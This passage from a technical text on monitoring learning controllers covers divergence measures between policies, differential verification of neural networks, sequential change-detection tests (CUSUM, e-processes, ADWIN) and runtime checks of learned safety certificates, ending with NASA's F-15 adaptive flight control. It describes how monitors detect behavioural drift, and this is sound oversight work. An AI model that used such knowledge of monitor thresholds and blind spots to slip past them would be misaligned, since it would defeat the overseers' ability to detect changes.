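Continuous actions, such as a speed or a steering angle, need a different formula. If both policies add normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to a chosen mean μ, the KL divergence is (μ_new − μ_old)² / 2σ². *CriticHack* (2026) studied robot policies that build up each action in five noisy steps, and applied the formula to each step and added the results. The experimenters had stored every step of each decision, so they only had to recompute what the initial policy would have done. They checked the method on the initial policy's own recordings, where the recomputed and stored means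 agreed to 3 parts in a million. Policies that had moved nearly the same distance had different outcomes, so the distance alone doesn't show whether a change is an improvement.

This formula is sensitive to the noise. If the vehicle's average speed rises by 0.1 metres per second, the divergence is 2 nats when σ is 0.05 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. For the same change in speed, the divergence grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, as *System Neural Diversity* (2023) illustrates. For controllers with little randomness, engineers may do better to measure the gap between the actions themselves. Hussing and colleagues add up these gaps over every step of a run. How to measure the gap depends on the type of action. *RevengeBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can reconstruct a game-playing program from its behaviour, records only whether two directions of movement differ, but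 measures how much two poker raises differ in size.

### How small differences compound

Total variation distance is also the smallest share of decisions on which the two versions can differ, over all ways of matching their random choices. This meaning helps with long runs of decisions. Suppose both versions of the vehicle draw the same random number between 0 and 1 at each approach. The old version brakes late if the number is below 0.02, and the new version does if it is below 0.06. They act differently only when the number is between 0.02 and 0.06, which happens in 4 percent of approaches, so the total variation distance is 4 percent.

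Now take two policies that one can match in this way on all but at most 1 percent of decisions, whatever the situation. The chance that they agree at every one of 100 steps is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 percent. The chance that they part at least once is therefore up to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If each of the vehicle's 50 approaches in a shift has a 4 percent chance of going differently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent.

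A single difference in action between the two policies may do no harm. A vehicle that brakes late but stops safely may resume its route. But the two policies may also face different situations from then on, and the 1 percent limit applies only while they face the same situations. Once the vehicle is in a different aisle, nearly every later action may differ.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a limit on how far the situations themselves can diverge. Let d be the share of time that a policy spends in each situation, with later steps counting for less by a factor γ per step. Then

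Σₛ |d_new(s) − d_old(s)| ≤ (2γ / (1 − γ)) × average TV

where the average runs over the situations that the old policy visits. With γ = 0.99, which looks ahead about 100 steps, an average total variation of 0.01 gives a limit of 1.98. The largest possible value is 2, so the theorem permits two policies that differ on 1 percent of decisions to spend their time in almost entirely different situations. Most systems will behave far better than this worst case, but the engineer has to show it by running them.

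### Which situations to count

An average over decisions depends on the mix of situations in it. Suppose the vehicle makes 990 of every 1,000 decisions in empty aisles, where the total variation is 0.001, and 10 near a person, where it is 0.5. Weighted by how often each situation occurs, the average is about 0.006. A probe set with equal numbers of the two situations would give about 0.25.

The weighted figure estimates how much has changed in ordinary work, here about 6 decisions in every 1,000. However, 5 of those 6 occur near a person, which the average alone would not show. Engineers should therefore weight the overall figure by how often the controller meets each situation, and report a separate figure for each rare or dangerous kind. The sample should include situations the controller has not met lately, because the churn that *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain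 Effect* describes can change its decisions there too.

The weights also depend on which policy was in control. *RevengeBench* always lets the original program play and tests what the reconstruction would have done in each position, so a reconstruction can't score well by steering the game towards positions where the right move is obvious. Simulated runs of the baseline likewise prevent a deployed controller's new policy from choosing the situations in which it is tested, but they miss any place that only the new policy goes, such as a narrow aisle that the vehicle has learned to use as a short cut. Shadow runs on live data miss places that only the baseline would go, so engineers should use both samples.

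### Distance between trajectories

A trajectory is the sequence of states a system passes through, such as a vehicle's position and speed at each moment. Suppose one policy's trajectories always end with the vehicle stopped 1 metre from a shelf, another's always end with it stopped 0.98 metres away, and a third's always end with it hitting the shelf. The total variation between any two of these policies' trajectory distributions is 1, and the KL divergence is infinite, because no two of the policies ever produce the same trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (2018) uses an example of this kind to argue for the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the trajectories are.

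To find it, match the trajectories from one policy with those from the other so as to make the average gap as small as possible:

W(P, Q) = min over matchings of the average of d(X, Y)

where X is a trajectory from the new policy, Y is its partner from the old one, and d is the gap between them. If d is the difference in stopping point, the Wasserstein distance is 2 centimetres between the policies that stop safely and 1 metre between the collision and the 1-metre stop.

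Someone has to choose d, and *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) warns that straight-line distance may not suit the task. Two vehicles on opposite sides of a shelf may be 1 metre apart in a straight line but 40 metres apart by the aisles. The average can also hide rare changes. If late braking carries the vehicle half a metre further, and it increases from 2 to 6 percent of approaches, the distance is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 metres, the same as if the vehicle stopped 2 centimetres later on every approach.

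Trajectory measures need many runs. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) starts pairs of simulated runs from the same state, one under each policy, and averages the largest gap between the two runs in each pair. Because the two runs use independent random numbers, they can diverge even when the policies are identical, so an alarm threshold should lie above the gap between repeated runs of the baseline.

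An alternative that takes less computation is to pool the actions from many runs into a histogram for each policy. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) did this to compare robot policies with human demonstrations, and found a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.06 for one design and 0.07 for another. But pooling discards the order of the actions, so a vehicle that brakes and then turns has the same histogram as one that turns and then brakes.

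### Proving a limit on the difference

All the measurements so far depend on samples, so they can miss differences in situations that were not tested. Differential verification instead proves a limit on the difference between two networks' outputs for every input in a chosen region. The usual target is ε-equivalence, which means that this difference is at most ε.

An obvious method is to work out the range of each network's output and subtract one from the other, but this gives poor results. In the braking network, for readings from 0 to 2, the baseline's score lies between 0 and 14 and the changed network's between 0 and 13.98. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference lies between −13.98 and 14. Differential verification follows both networks layer by layer and keeps track of the difference itself:

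difference leaving a layer = weight change × incoming signal + new weights × difference arriving

plus any change in the constants that the layer adds. In the example only one weight has changed, by 0.01, so the difference in score is 0.01x and never exceeds 0.02. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an even simpler case, two identical copies of a network, where tracking the difference gives exactly zero.

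The ReLU rule complicates the calculation, because a unit may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. The verifier then uses a range that is certain to contain the true difference but may be wider than necessary. If the range is too wide to prove the limit, the verifier cuts the region in half and tries again on each part. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that works this way. They tested it on 306 questions comparing aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden units, with pruned versions that had some of those units removed. Within two minutes per question, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 150 cases and found an input that broke the limit in 153.

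Retraining is closer to what a learning controller does. Teuber and colleagues also pruned digit-reading networks, trained them further, and asked 3,200 questions about the results. The largest network had three layers of 1,024 units. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 484 cases, against 106 without difference tracking, and found counterexamples in 310. About three-quarters of the questions were undecided. The input regions were also small, covering either slight changes to every pixel of a reference image or any change to 15 to 24 pixels. Each proof therefore applies only to variations of one example image, which are far from everything a camera might see.

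ε-equivalence also doesn't guarantee that two networks choose the same action, because even a tiny permitted difference can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal scores. The two braking networks are equivalent within 0.02, but they choose different actions for readings between 1 and about 1.0014. Engineers may therefore want to prove that both networks always have the same top-scoring action. VeryDiff proved slightly fewer such cases when it tracked the difference between the networks (1,401) than when it didn't (1,433).

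Teuber and colleagues solve this by requiring the same choice only where the baseline gives its preferred action a probability of at least, say, 90 percent. They tried this over wider input regions on small networks that classify particle collisions. Of 1,600 such claims, VeryDiff proved 77 and found counterexamples to 1,427, though some of the retrained networks had lost much of their accuracy. Restricting the claim to confident decisions makes it easier to prove but leaves out the close decisions, where learning is most likely to change the action.

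In tests on rice classification, the method's advantage over separate analysis shrank as the weights moved further apart and when the number of hidden layers rose from two to four. Because the method works best for small changes, a team could compare each update with the one before and add up the limits. If five successive updates each stay within 0.01 of the previous version over the same region, the last is within 0.05 of the baseline. Total variation and Wasserstein distances can also be added this way, but KL divergence cannot.

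One bad input, however rare, defeats a proof that two networks are equivalent. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, instead prove that two networks stay within ε of each other on at least a stated share of inputs. They point out that an ordinary verifier would fail a network that deviates on 0.5 percent of inputs just as it would one that deviates on 10 percent. Their tool handled image networks with five layers of 2,048 units. In one test, accepting 99.99 percent coverage instead of complete coverage let the inputs vary over a range about 9 percent larger. The calculation assumes that inputs vary independently, which camera pixels and sensor readings seldom do. The stated share is also a share of possible inputs, so the networks may agree on a different share of the inputs that the controller meets in service, and the 0.01 percent left uncovered could be the emergencies.

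Engineers can save some work by reusing the baseline's proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) did this for compressed networks and found that much of the old proof stayed valid when compression only rounded the weights, but less did when it removed units. Equivalence research on very large models has a different purpose. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) covers methods for checking that two pieces of software run the same model correctly, not for measuring what a model has learned.

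All these proofs compare two fixed networks, so they could not keep up with a controller that updates many times a second. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) describes a system that checks each output as the network produces it. The system keeps the baseline's weights frozen and lets learned additions adjust its internal signals. It uses the adjusted output only if every possible answer keeps at least e^(−H) times the probability that the baseline gave it, where H is a limit that the designers set. Otherwise, it uses the baseline's answer. With H = 0.04, a braking controller built this way could not raise a 2 percent chance of late braking above about 5.8 percent, however badly the additions had learned. The main experiments tested networks that classify items in a graph, not controllers, and the system took 1.42 times as long to run as the baseline alone. The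 limit applies to each decision separately, so permitted differences can still compound over a shift.

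## Deciding when a difference is a real change

A controller that has learned nothing new will still brake late more often in some weeks than in others, so an engineer who monitors it for months needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The rule should rarely raise false alarms and should detect a real change after the controller has made only a few decisions, but reducing false alarms usually delays detection.

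### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

In a fixed-sample test, the engineer decides in advance how much data to collect and tests the data once. For example, the engineer might count late braking over 1,000 approaches and declare a change if the count is so high that the baseline would reach it only 5 percent of the time. This test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when used once. If the engineer repeats it every week on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, after 20 weeks, and 93 percent after a year. If the engineer adds each week's data to the old data and tests the total, the risk grows more slowly because the samples overlap, but it still approaches certainty if the testing never ends.

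A sequential test sets its threshold for the whole series of looks at the data. False alarms are usually measured by the average run length, the mean number of decisions before an alarm when nothing has changed. The other measure is the detection delay. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that researchers usually judge this delay by its worst case over all possible change times.

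*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. In its simulated data, the average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th reading. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM test raised its alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

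### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. The engineer first states how probable each observation is under the old policy and under the new policy that the test should detect. For the warehouse vehicle, these are late braking in 2 percent of approaches and in 6 percent. After each approach, the test does the following:

1. It divides the new probability of what happened by the old one and takes the logarithm. Late braking gives 1.0986 and timely braking gives −0.0417, the same logarithms as in the KL calculation.
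2. It adds the result to the score.
3. If the score is now below zero, it resets the score to zero.
4. If the score has reached the threshold, it raises an alarm.

As a formula,

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(p_new(xₙ) / p_old(xₙ)))

One late stop lifts the score from 0 to about 1.1, and 27 timely stops bring it back to zero. The score usually returns to zero between late stops at the baseline rate of one in 50, but usually doesn't at one in 17, so it climbs. Before any reset to zero, the average step is −0.0189 under the old policy and +0.0267 under the new one, the latter being the KL divergence of the new policy from the old. Without the reset, months of good braking would build up a large negative score, which a later change would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

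A threshold of ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, gives a mean of at least a million approaches between false alarms. At 50 approaches a shift, that is 20,000 shifts. If approaches are independent, the delay is roughly

13.8 / 0.0267 ≈ 517 approaches

or about ten shifts. In that time the vehicle brakes late about 31 times, where the baseline would have done so about 10 times. Lowering the threshold to ln(1,000), about 6.9, cuts the delay only by half, to 258 approaches, but reduces the guaranteed interval between false alarms to a thousand.

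When false alarms must be rare, no other test can do much better than CUSUM on the same data, a result that *Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits to Gary Lorden in 1971. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that a mean of γ decisions between false alarms requires ln γ nats of evidence, and each decision after the change supplies only as many nats as the KL divergence. That paper tries to detect when a language model starts to invent facts, and its signals carry about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word), 130 times what one approach of the vehicle provides. An engineer who needs a faster alarm should therefore look for a more informative measurement, such as the distance at which the vehicle starts to brake.

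An action that the baseline could never take has an infinite ratio, so CUSUM raises the alarm the first time it happens.

The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM for measurements such as braking distance. It converts each measurement to z, the number of standard deviations above the baseline mean, subtracts a small allowance k, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest value so far by a threshold h. CUSUM resets its total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, while Page-Hinkley never resets, but with the same settings the two tests raise the same alarms.

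MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a chapter from a textbook on data streams, advises setting k to half the change one wants to detect, in standard deviations, and h to ln(1/δ), where δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms. For normally distributed measurements, this h matches the calculation above only if the change is one standard deviation. For a change of d standard deviations, h should be ln(1/δ) / d. To detect a rise of half a standard deviation in braking distance, with a million approaches between false alarms, k is 0.25 and h is 27.6, which gives a delay of about 110 approaches.

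The chapter also lets users estimate the normal mean from the incoming data. For a learning controller, this has the same weakness as a rolling reference, so the mean should come from the saved baseline.

### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM requires the new policy's probabilities, which engineers seldom know. If they set it for a rise to 6 percent and the true rate becomes 4 percent, the average step is only 0.04 × 1.0986 − 0.96 × 0.0417 = 0.0039, and the delay grows to about 3,510 approaches. The average step is zero at a true rate of about 3.65 percent and negative below that. At 3 percent, for example, the score keeps falling back to zero and an alarm comes only by chance.

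One remedy is to run several CUSUMs, each set for a different rate, and average their likelihood ratios, e^W, where W is each CUSUM's score. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo prove in *E-detectors* (2022) that the average keeps the same false-alarm guarantee at the same threshold. With four CUSUMs, the highest one needs at most four times the usual likelihood ratio to raise an alarm on its own, which adds at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats to the score it must reach. The table shows approximate delays, all with at least a million approaches between false alarms.

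| True rate of late braking | CUSUM set for 6% | CUSUM set for the true rate | Average of four, set for 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | no reliable alarm | 6,240 | 6,860 |
| 4% | 3,510 | 1,740 | 1,920 |
| 6% | 517 | 517 | 568 |
| 10% | 191 | 164 | 180 |

Averaging lengthens the detection delay by about 10 percent compared with knowing the true rate, but it detects changes that a single CUSUM would miss. All four tests detect only a rise in late braking. A fall may also be new behaviour, for example if the vehicle has begun to stop far too early, and detecting it requires another set of tests.

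Another approach estimates the new rate from the data and uses the estimate in the ratio. The standard version, the generalised likelihood ratio test, checks every possible time of change, so its memory use and computing time grow with the length of the record. Shin and colleagues note that engineers can limit the test to a recent window, but that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

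### Adaptive windows

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the window's length to the data. It works as follows:

1. Add the newest value to a window of recent values.
2. Split the window into an older part and a newer part, and compare their averages. Repeat this for many split points.
3. If any two averages differ by more than a limit ε, report a change and drop the oldest values.
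4. Otherwise keep everything, so the window grows while nothing changes.

For values between 0 and 1, the limit in the standard version is

ε = √(ln(4n / δ) / 2m), with m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is the accepted risk. The user doesn't have to supply the old rate, the new rate or a window length. To save memory, ADWIN stores summaries of groups of values and splits only between groups.

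This convenience delays detection when the event is rare. Suppose the window holds 100,000 approaches and δ is one in a million. A rise in late braking from 2 to 6 percent exceeds the limit only after about 9,200 approaches at the new rate, compared with 517 for CUSUM. The delay is long because the formula allows for the widest possible variation between 0 and 1, whereas late braking at 2 percent varies much less. MOA describes this limit as loose and suggests that other tests inside ADWIN may react faster in practice.

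ADWIN guarantees that the chance of a false report at each step is at most δ, provided the values are independent and their average has not changed. Over a million decisions, a δ of 0.05 permits 50,000 false reports. ADWIN also discards old data after a change, which makes it a rolling reference, so engineers who use it still need to compare the controller's behaviour with the saved baseline.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

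Some sequential tests let an engineer look after every decision and stop for any reason without raising the risk of a false alarm. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each observation multiplies it by a factor whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true. For the vehicle, the factor can be the likelihood ratio, which is 3 for late braking and 0.959 for timely braking. Its average at the baseline rate is

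0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1

so the bettor cannot expect a profit while the vehicle behaves as before. Capital that grows in this way is an example of an e-process. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to at most α. If the engineer raises an alarm at a capital of 20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5 percent over the whole deployment, however often anyone looks.

A single e-process is slow to react if the change comes late. A change at the start would take about 112 approaches to detect at this threshold. After 1,000 unchanged approaches, the bettor has typically lost nearly all the capital, and detection takes about 820. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process at every observation and adding them up:

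Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

where Lₙ is the latest factor. The bettor in effect brings one new unit of money to each approach and bets everything. If nothing has changed, the average capital after n approaches is at most n, so it takes at least a million approaches on average to reach a million. They prove this without assuming that observations are independent or identically distributed. What they give up is the 5 percent limit over the whole deployment, because a sum that keeps receiving new money will eventually raise a false alarm.

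The proof requires each factor to average at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. For the vehicle, the chance of late braking must be at most 2 percent whatever the recent history. If it is 10 percent on wet days and nearly zero on dry ones, the guarantee fails even if the overall rate is 2 percent. An engineer can set a higher baseline rate for wet days or choose a more cautious claim. For example, Shin and colleagues tracked the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's results, assuming only that no game's margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before the change. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the test detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

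*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies betting to a direct comparison between a baseline and a current model. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ turns the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′ into a bet, which multiplies the capital by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

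The network then learns from the scores to place better bets on later prompts. If the two models behave alike, the two φ terms cancel on average. Dividing by e^ε makes every bet slightly unfavourable, so changes within a chosen tolerance don't build up into an alarm. This test suits a controller that keeps learning, because its guarantee holds as long as every version so far has stayed within the tolerance, even if the versions differ.

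Conformal martingales are bets that don't require the engineer to state any probabilities. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses them to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. The procedure is:

1. Give each observation a score for how unusual it is.
2. Rank it among all the observations so far. The share that are at least as unusual is its p-value, with ties broken at random.
3. Multiply the capital by a factor that is large for small p-values and averages 1 if all p-values are equally likely. One choice is 1 / (2√p), which gives 5 when p is 0.01 and 0.5 when p is 1.
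4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α.

The guarantee holds if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The test therefore avoids what *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) calls CUSUM's very strong assumptions about the data before and after a change. But a control log is rarely exchangeable. A vehicle's speed depends on its speed a moment earlier, so a conformal test on raw speeds would soon raise an alarm even if the controller hadn't changed. Better inputs are one summary per shift, or the controller's answers to probe situations presented in random order. A missed change also becomes harder to detect over time, because observations made after the change join the group used for ranking, and similar ones no longer look unusual.

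### Correlated decisions and varying rewards

Correlation between approaches can invalidate a false-alarm guarantee. Suppose a software fault logs every approach twice. Each late stop then adds 2.2 to the score instead of 1.1, so the score reaches 13.8 when the true evidence is 6.9. The guaranteed mean interval between false alarms falls from a million approaches to a thousand. Real correlation is less extreme, but a wet floor that causes several late stops in a row has a similar effect.

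Engineers can group decisions into blocks long enough to be nearly independent, such as whole shifts, and treat each block as one observation. The alarm then cannot sound until a block ends, and keeping only one total per block discards information about what happened inside it.

In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) developed a test that uses this information. They monitored trained agents that no longer learned. They assumed that episodes, which are complete runs of a task, are independent of each other, but they did not assume this of the steps within an episode. In HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-dimensional robot runs as fast as it can for 1,000 time steps per episode, rewards were correlated over hundreds of steps, and some parts of the episode were much noisier than others.

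The test first uses recorded episodes to estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the reward at each step varies and how rewards at different steps vary together. It then adds up the rewards with weights 1ᵀΣ⁻¹ (the column sums of the inverse matrix) and reports deterioration if the total is too low. Steps with noisy rewards get small weights. For example, suppose the rewards at two independent steps have variances of 1 and 100, and both fall by 1. The plain total falls by 2, which is 0.2 of its standard deviation of about 10. The weights are 1 and 0.01, so the weighted total falls by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation and five times the relative fall in the plain total. For normally distributed rewards that all fall by the same amount, Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test has a better chance of detecting the fall.

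Researchers set the alarm threshold by simulating the whole monitoring process. They drew complete episodes at random from the recordings, joined them into long runs, applied every test at every planned look, and noted the most extreme result in each run. They then chose the threshold that 5 percent of these runs crossed. This accounts for repeated looks, correlation within episodes and the use of several tests at once.

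They tried it on HalfCheetah, a humanoid that has to walk, and a pendulum the agent must hold upright, using 3,000 to 10,000 recorded episodes for each. In each changed scenario they made 100 runs of 30 or 50 episodes, testing 10 to 40 times per episode. False alarms stayed close to the intended 5 percent. When they increased the reward penalty for control effort, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test of the mean reward missed the change in the pendulum task even when the penalty tripled. In HalfCheetah, looking back over 5 episodes was enough to detect a 30 percent increase in the penalty quickly, but detecting a 10 percent increase required looking back over 50.

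The weighted test failed when the experimenters lengthened the pendulum, because some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. A modified version, run alongside two standard tests, gave reasonable results in every scenario. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent per 50 episodes still means roughly one false alarm every 1,000 episodes, which may be too many for a controller in constant use.

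These experiments changed the environment but not the policy. A test of rewards would also miss a change like Composer's, which its reward did not penalise. But the method works on any signal that repeats in episodes. An engineer could apply it to the gap between the current controller's actions and the baseline's in a shadow run, and look for a rise in that gap instead of a fall.

### Many monitors at once

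A team might monitor late braking separately in 100 parts of a warehouse. If each monitor has a threshold of a million, the guaranteed mean interval before any of them raises a false alarm is only 10,000 approaches per area. Raising each threshold to 100 million restores the original guarantee. The threshold's natural logarithm rises from 13.8 to 18.4, so detecting an increase in late braking from 2 to 6 percent in one area takes 689 approaches instead of 517. The delay grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of monitors.

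If learning has changed braking everywhere, the team can do better by averaging the 100 likelihood ratios and raising an alarm when the average reaches a million. A result that Shin and colleagues proved for mixtures shows that the guarantee holds even if the areas are correlated, provided that each monitor's bets are fair given the shared history. The alarm never comes later than it would if the team waited for the first of the 100 separate monitors to reach the higher threshold.

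### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used betting to check a safety argument while a robot works. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting score. But when a neural network learns B from examples, the last condition may fail in some states or stop holding when the environment changes.

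The monitor bets that the danger score will rise. At each step it multiplies its capital by

1 + λ × (B(next state) − B(current state))

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier steps only. If the score rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and λ is 5, the capital grows by 10 percent. The monitor bets more after a consistent rise and nothing while recent scores have been falling overall. It raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, so in each episode the chance of a false alarm is at most α.

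Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated systems with α set to 5 percent, running 1,000 episodes from each of 1,000 starting states. With two valid certificates, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 percent. With two invalid ones, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent from about 80 percent of starting states. A simpler monitor, which used only the ratio of the current danger score to the initial one, had an alarm rate above 5 percent from 18 percent of starting states with one invalid certificate and 24 percent with the other.

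The test statistic resets to 1 at the start of every episode, so the risk of a false alarm accumulates over a deployment. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over 1,000 episodes, the engineer can allow each episode 0.005 percent, but this raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000.

The policy and the certificate both stay fixed within an episode, and retraining happens only between episodes, which is a restriction for a controller that learns continuously. If the policy changes during an episode while B stays the same, the false-alarm limit still holds as long as the certificate is valid for every version of the policy that acts. But nobody will have checked the certificate for versions that did not exist at the start. An alarm then means that the condition probably failed under at least one version, but it does not show which one. If learning changes B as well, the danger score may jump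 even though the robot has hardly moved. The monitor can avoid this by scoring both the current and the next state with the version of B it had before the step. That keeps the bets fair, but the original limit on the chance of leaving the safe region no longer applies, because it depends on one certificate holding throughout.

Starting a new episode at every update would satisfy the restriction, but if the controller updates 50 times a second, no episode would last long enough to provide the evidence needed for an alarm. The simplest solution is for the controller to collect data during an episode and update only when the episode ends. Where that is impractical, engineers can carry the capital across updates and log which version made each decision.

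### Testing the detector

All these guarantees rest on assumptions that may fail in a particular system, so engineers should test a detector on changes they make themselves. MOA lists three measures: the mean time between false alarms, the mean time to detection, and the share of changes missed. The last two depend on the size of the change, so the test needs changes of several sizes.

For the vehicle, the engineer can alter the saved baseline's decisions in a simulator. To raise late braking from 2 to 6 percent, the simulator delays 4.08 percent of the otherwise on-time stops, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0408 ≈ 0.06. Other runs use late-braking rates of 3, 4 and 10 percent. Each change should begin at a random moment after a period of normal operation, since some detectors react differently after a long unchanged record. Some runs should raise the rate gradually or alter decisions only near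 people.

Randomly delayed stops are independent of each other, but learning may change every decision in one aisle and none elsewhere. Engineers should therefore also test the detector on policies that have learned something unwanted, for instance by training copies of the baseline on a deliberately faulty reward. They can measure how far each copy has moved from the baseline and group the results by that distance. They should also test a harmless alteration, such as swapping two hidden units, which should not trigger a detector that monitors decisions.

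The engineer must decide beforehand how long a detector has to respond before a change counts as missed. The results should include both the mean delay and the number of missed changes. A detector that finds only the easiest 20 of 100 changes may have a shorter mean delay than one that finds all 100, because the mean leaves out missed changes.

To show with 95 percent confidence that false alarms occur less than once per million decisions, an engineer needs about 3 million independent decisions from the unchanged baseline with no alarms. These decisions must come from runs that were not used to set the alarm threshold. Testing for a rate this low usually requires simulation.

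Cao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simulated robot arm whose policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They used three household tasks and six faults, with 30 runs per fault, and recorded whether the arm left a permitted workspace. They then repeated the runs, stopping the arm at the alarm. For these tests they lowered the alarm threshold early in each episode, which raised the permitted false-alarm risk to about 27 percent. However, none of the 30 runs without a fault caused an alarm.

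| Fault | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the workspace without the stop | Runs that left it with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement rotated by 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Movement rotated by 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Movement rotated by 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 |

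The stronger push caused more alarms than the weaker one, but also more exits that the monitor failed to prevent. In many of these failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. A large change provides more evidence per decision but can do harm sooner, so engineers should report how often the alarm came before the harm as well as the average delay.

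## A worked case: monitoring the learning neural network on NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme put a learning neural network into a modified F-15 fighter to test whether it could help a pilot land a damaged aircraft. Engineers and university researchers built monitors for the network's input, learning and output. In later flight tests, the aircraft sometimes handled badly even though the learning had settled.

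### The two designs

A flight computer needs to know how the aircraft responds to its controls, for example how strongly it pitches when a tail surface moves by one degree. Engineers describe these responses with numbers called stability and control derivatives. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a fact sheet, lists four parts in the first design:

1. A pre-trained neural network, based on wind-tunnel data, estimates the derivatives. It stays fixed throughout the flight.
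2. An identification program estimates the actual derivatives from the aircraft's motion.
3. An online learning network, called a Dynamic Cell Structure, learns the differences between these two estimates.
4. A control program uses the corrected derivatives to move the control surfaces.

The aircraft carries the pre-trained network as a baseline, and the online network stores only differences from that baseline. Engineers can therefore see what the system has learned by looking at the online network's output. NASA tested the non-learning parts in 15 flights in 1999.

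The second design makes no attempt to identify what has changed. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe a conventional control law with a sigma-pi neural network beside it. A reference model first works out how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. The control law calculates the surface movements needed for that response and corrects any remaining error. The network then adds its own correction,

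U = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

where each b is an input, such as the pilot's pitch command, and each w is a weight. A sigma-pi network can also multiply inputs together, but Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, explain that the team left these products out to keep the number of weights small. The first version to fly had 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw. For the same readings, U is exactly the difference between the command with learning and the command without it.

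The weights change according to the rule

rate of change of W = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × W)

where W is the list of weights, B is the list of inputs, Z is a learning signal calculated from the error, G sets the speed of learning and L sets the amount of damping. The first term changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The second pulls every weight back towards zero. For one constant input b, the two terms balance when the weight reaches a size of b / L. With b = 1 and L = 0.5, a weight that starts at zero never grows beyond 2, however long the error lasts. The computer applied the rule 80 times a second.

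### A boundary around normal flight

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues built monitors for the first design and tested them in an F-15 simulator. One monitor checks the data entering the online network. It uses support vector data description, which learns a boundary around examples of normal data and needs no examples of failures. This suits aircraft damage, because nobody can list every way an aircraft may break.

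The researchers simulated 40 seconds of normal flight and saved 20 data points a second, or 800 in all. Each point combined readings such as speed and altitude with the errors in three derivatives. In its basic form, the method finds the smallest sphere, with centre a and radius R, that contains every point:

minimise R², subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every point xᵢ

Real flight data rarely fill a sphere, so the researchers replaced ordinary distance with a measure based on similarity,

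K(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / s²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting s controls how quickly it falls. A new point z counts as normal if

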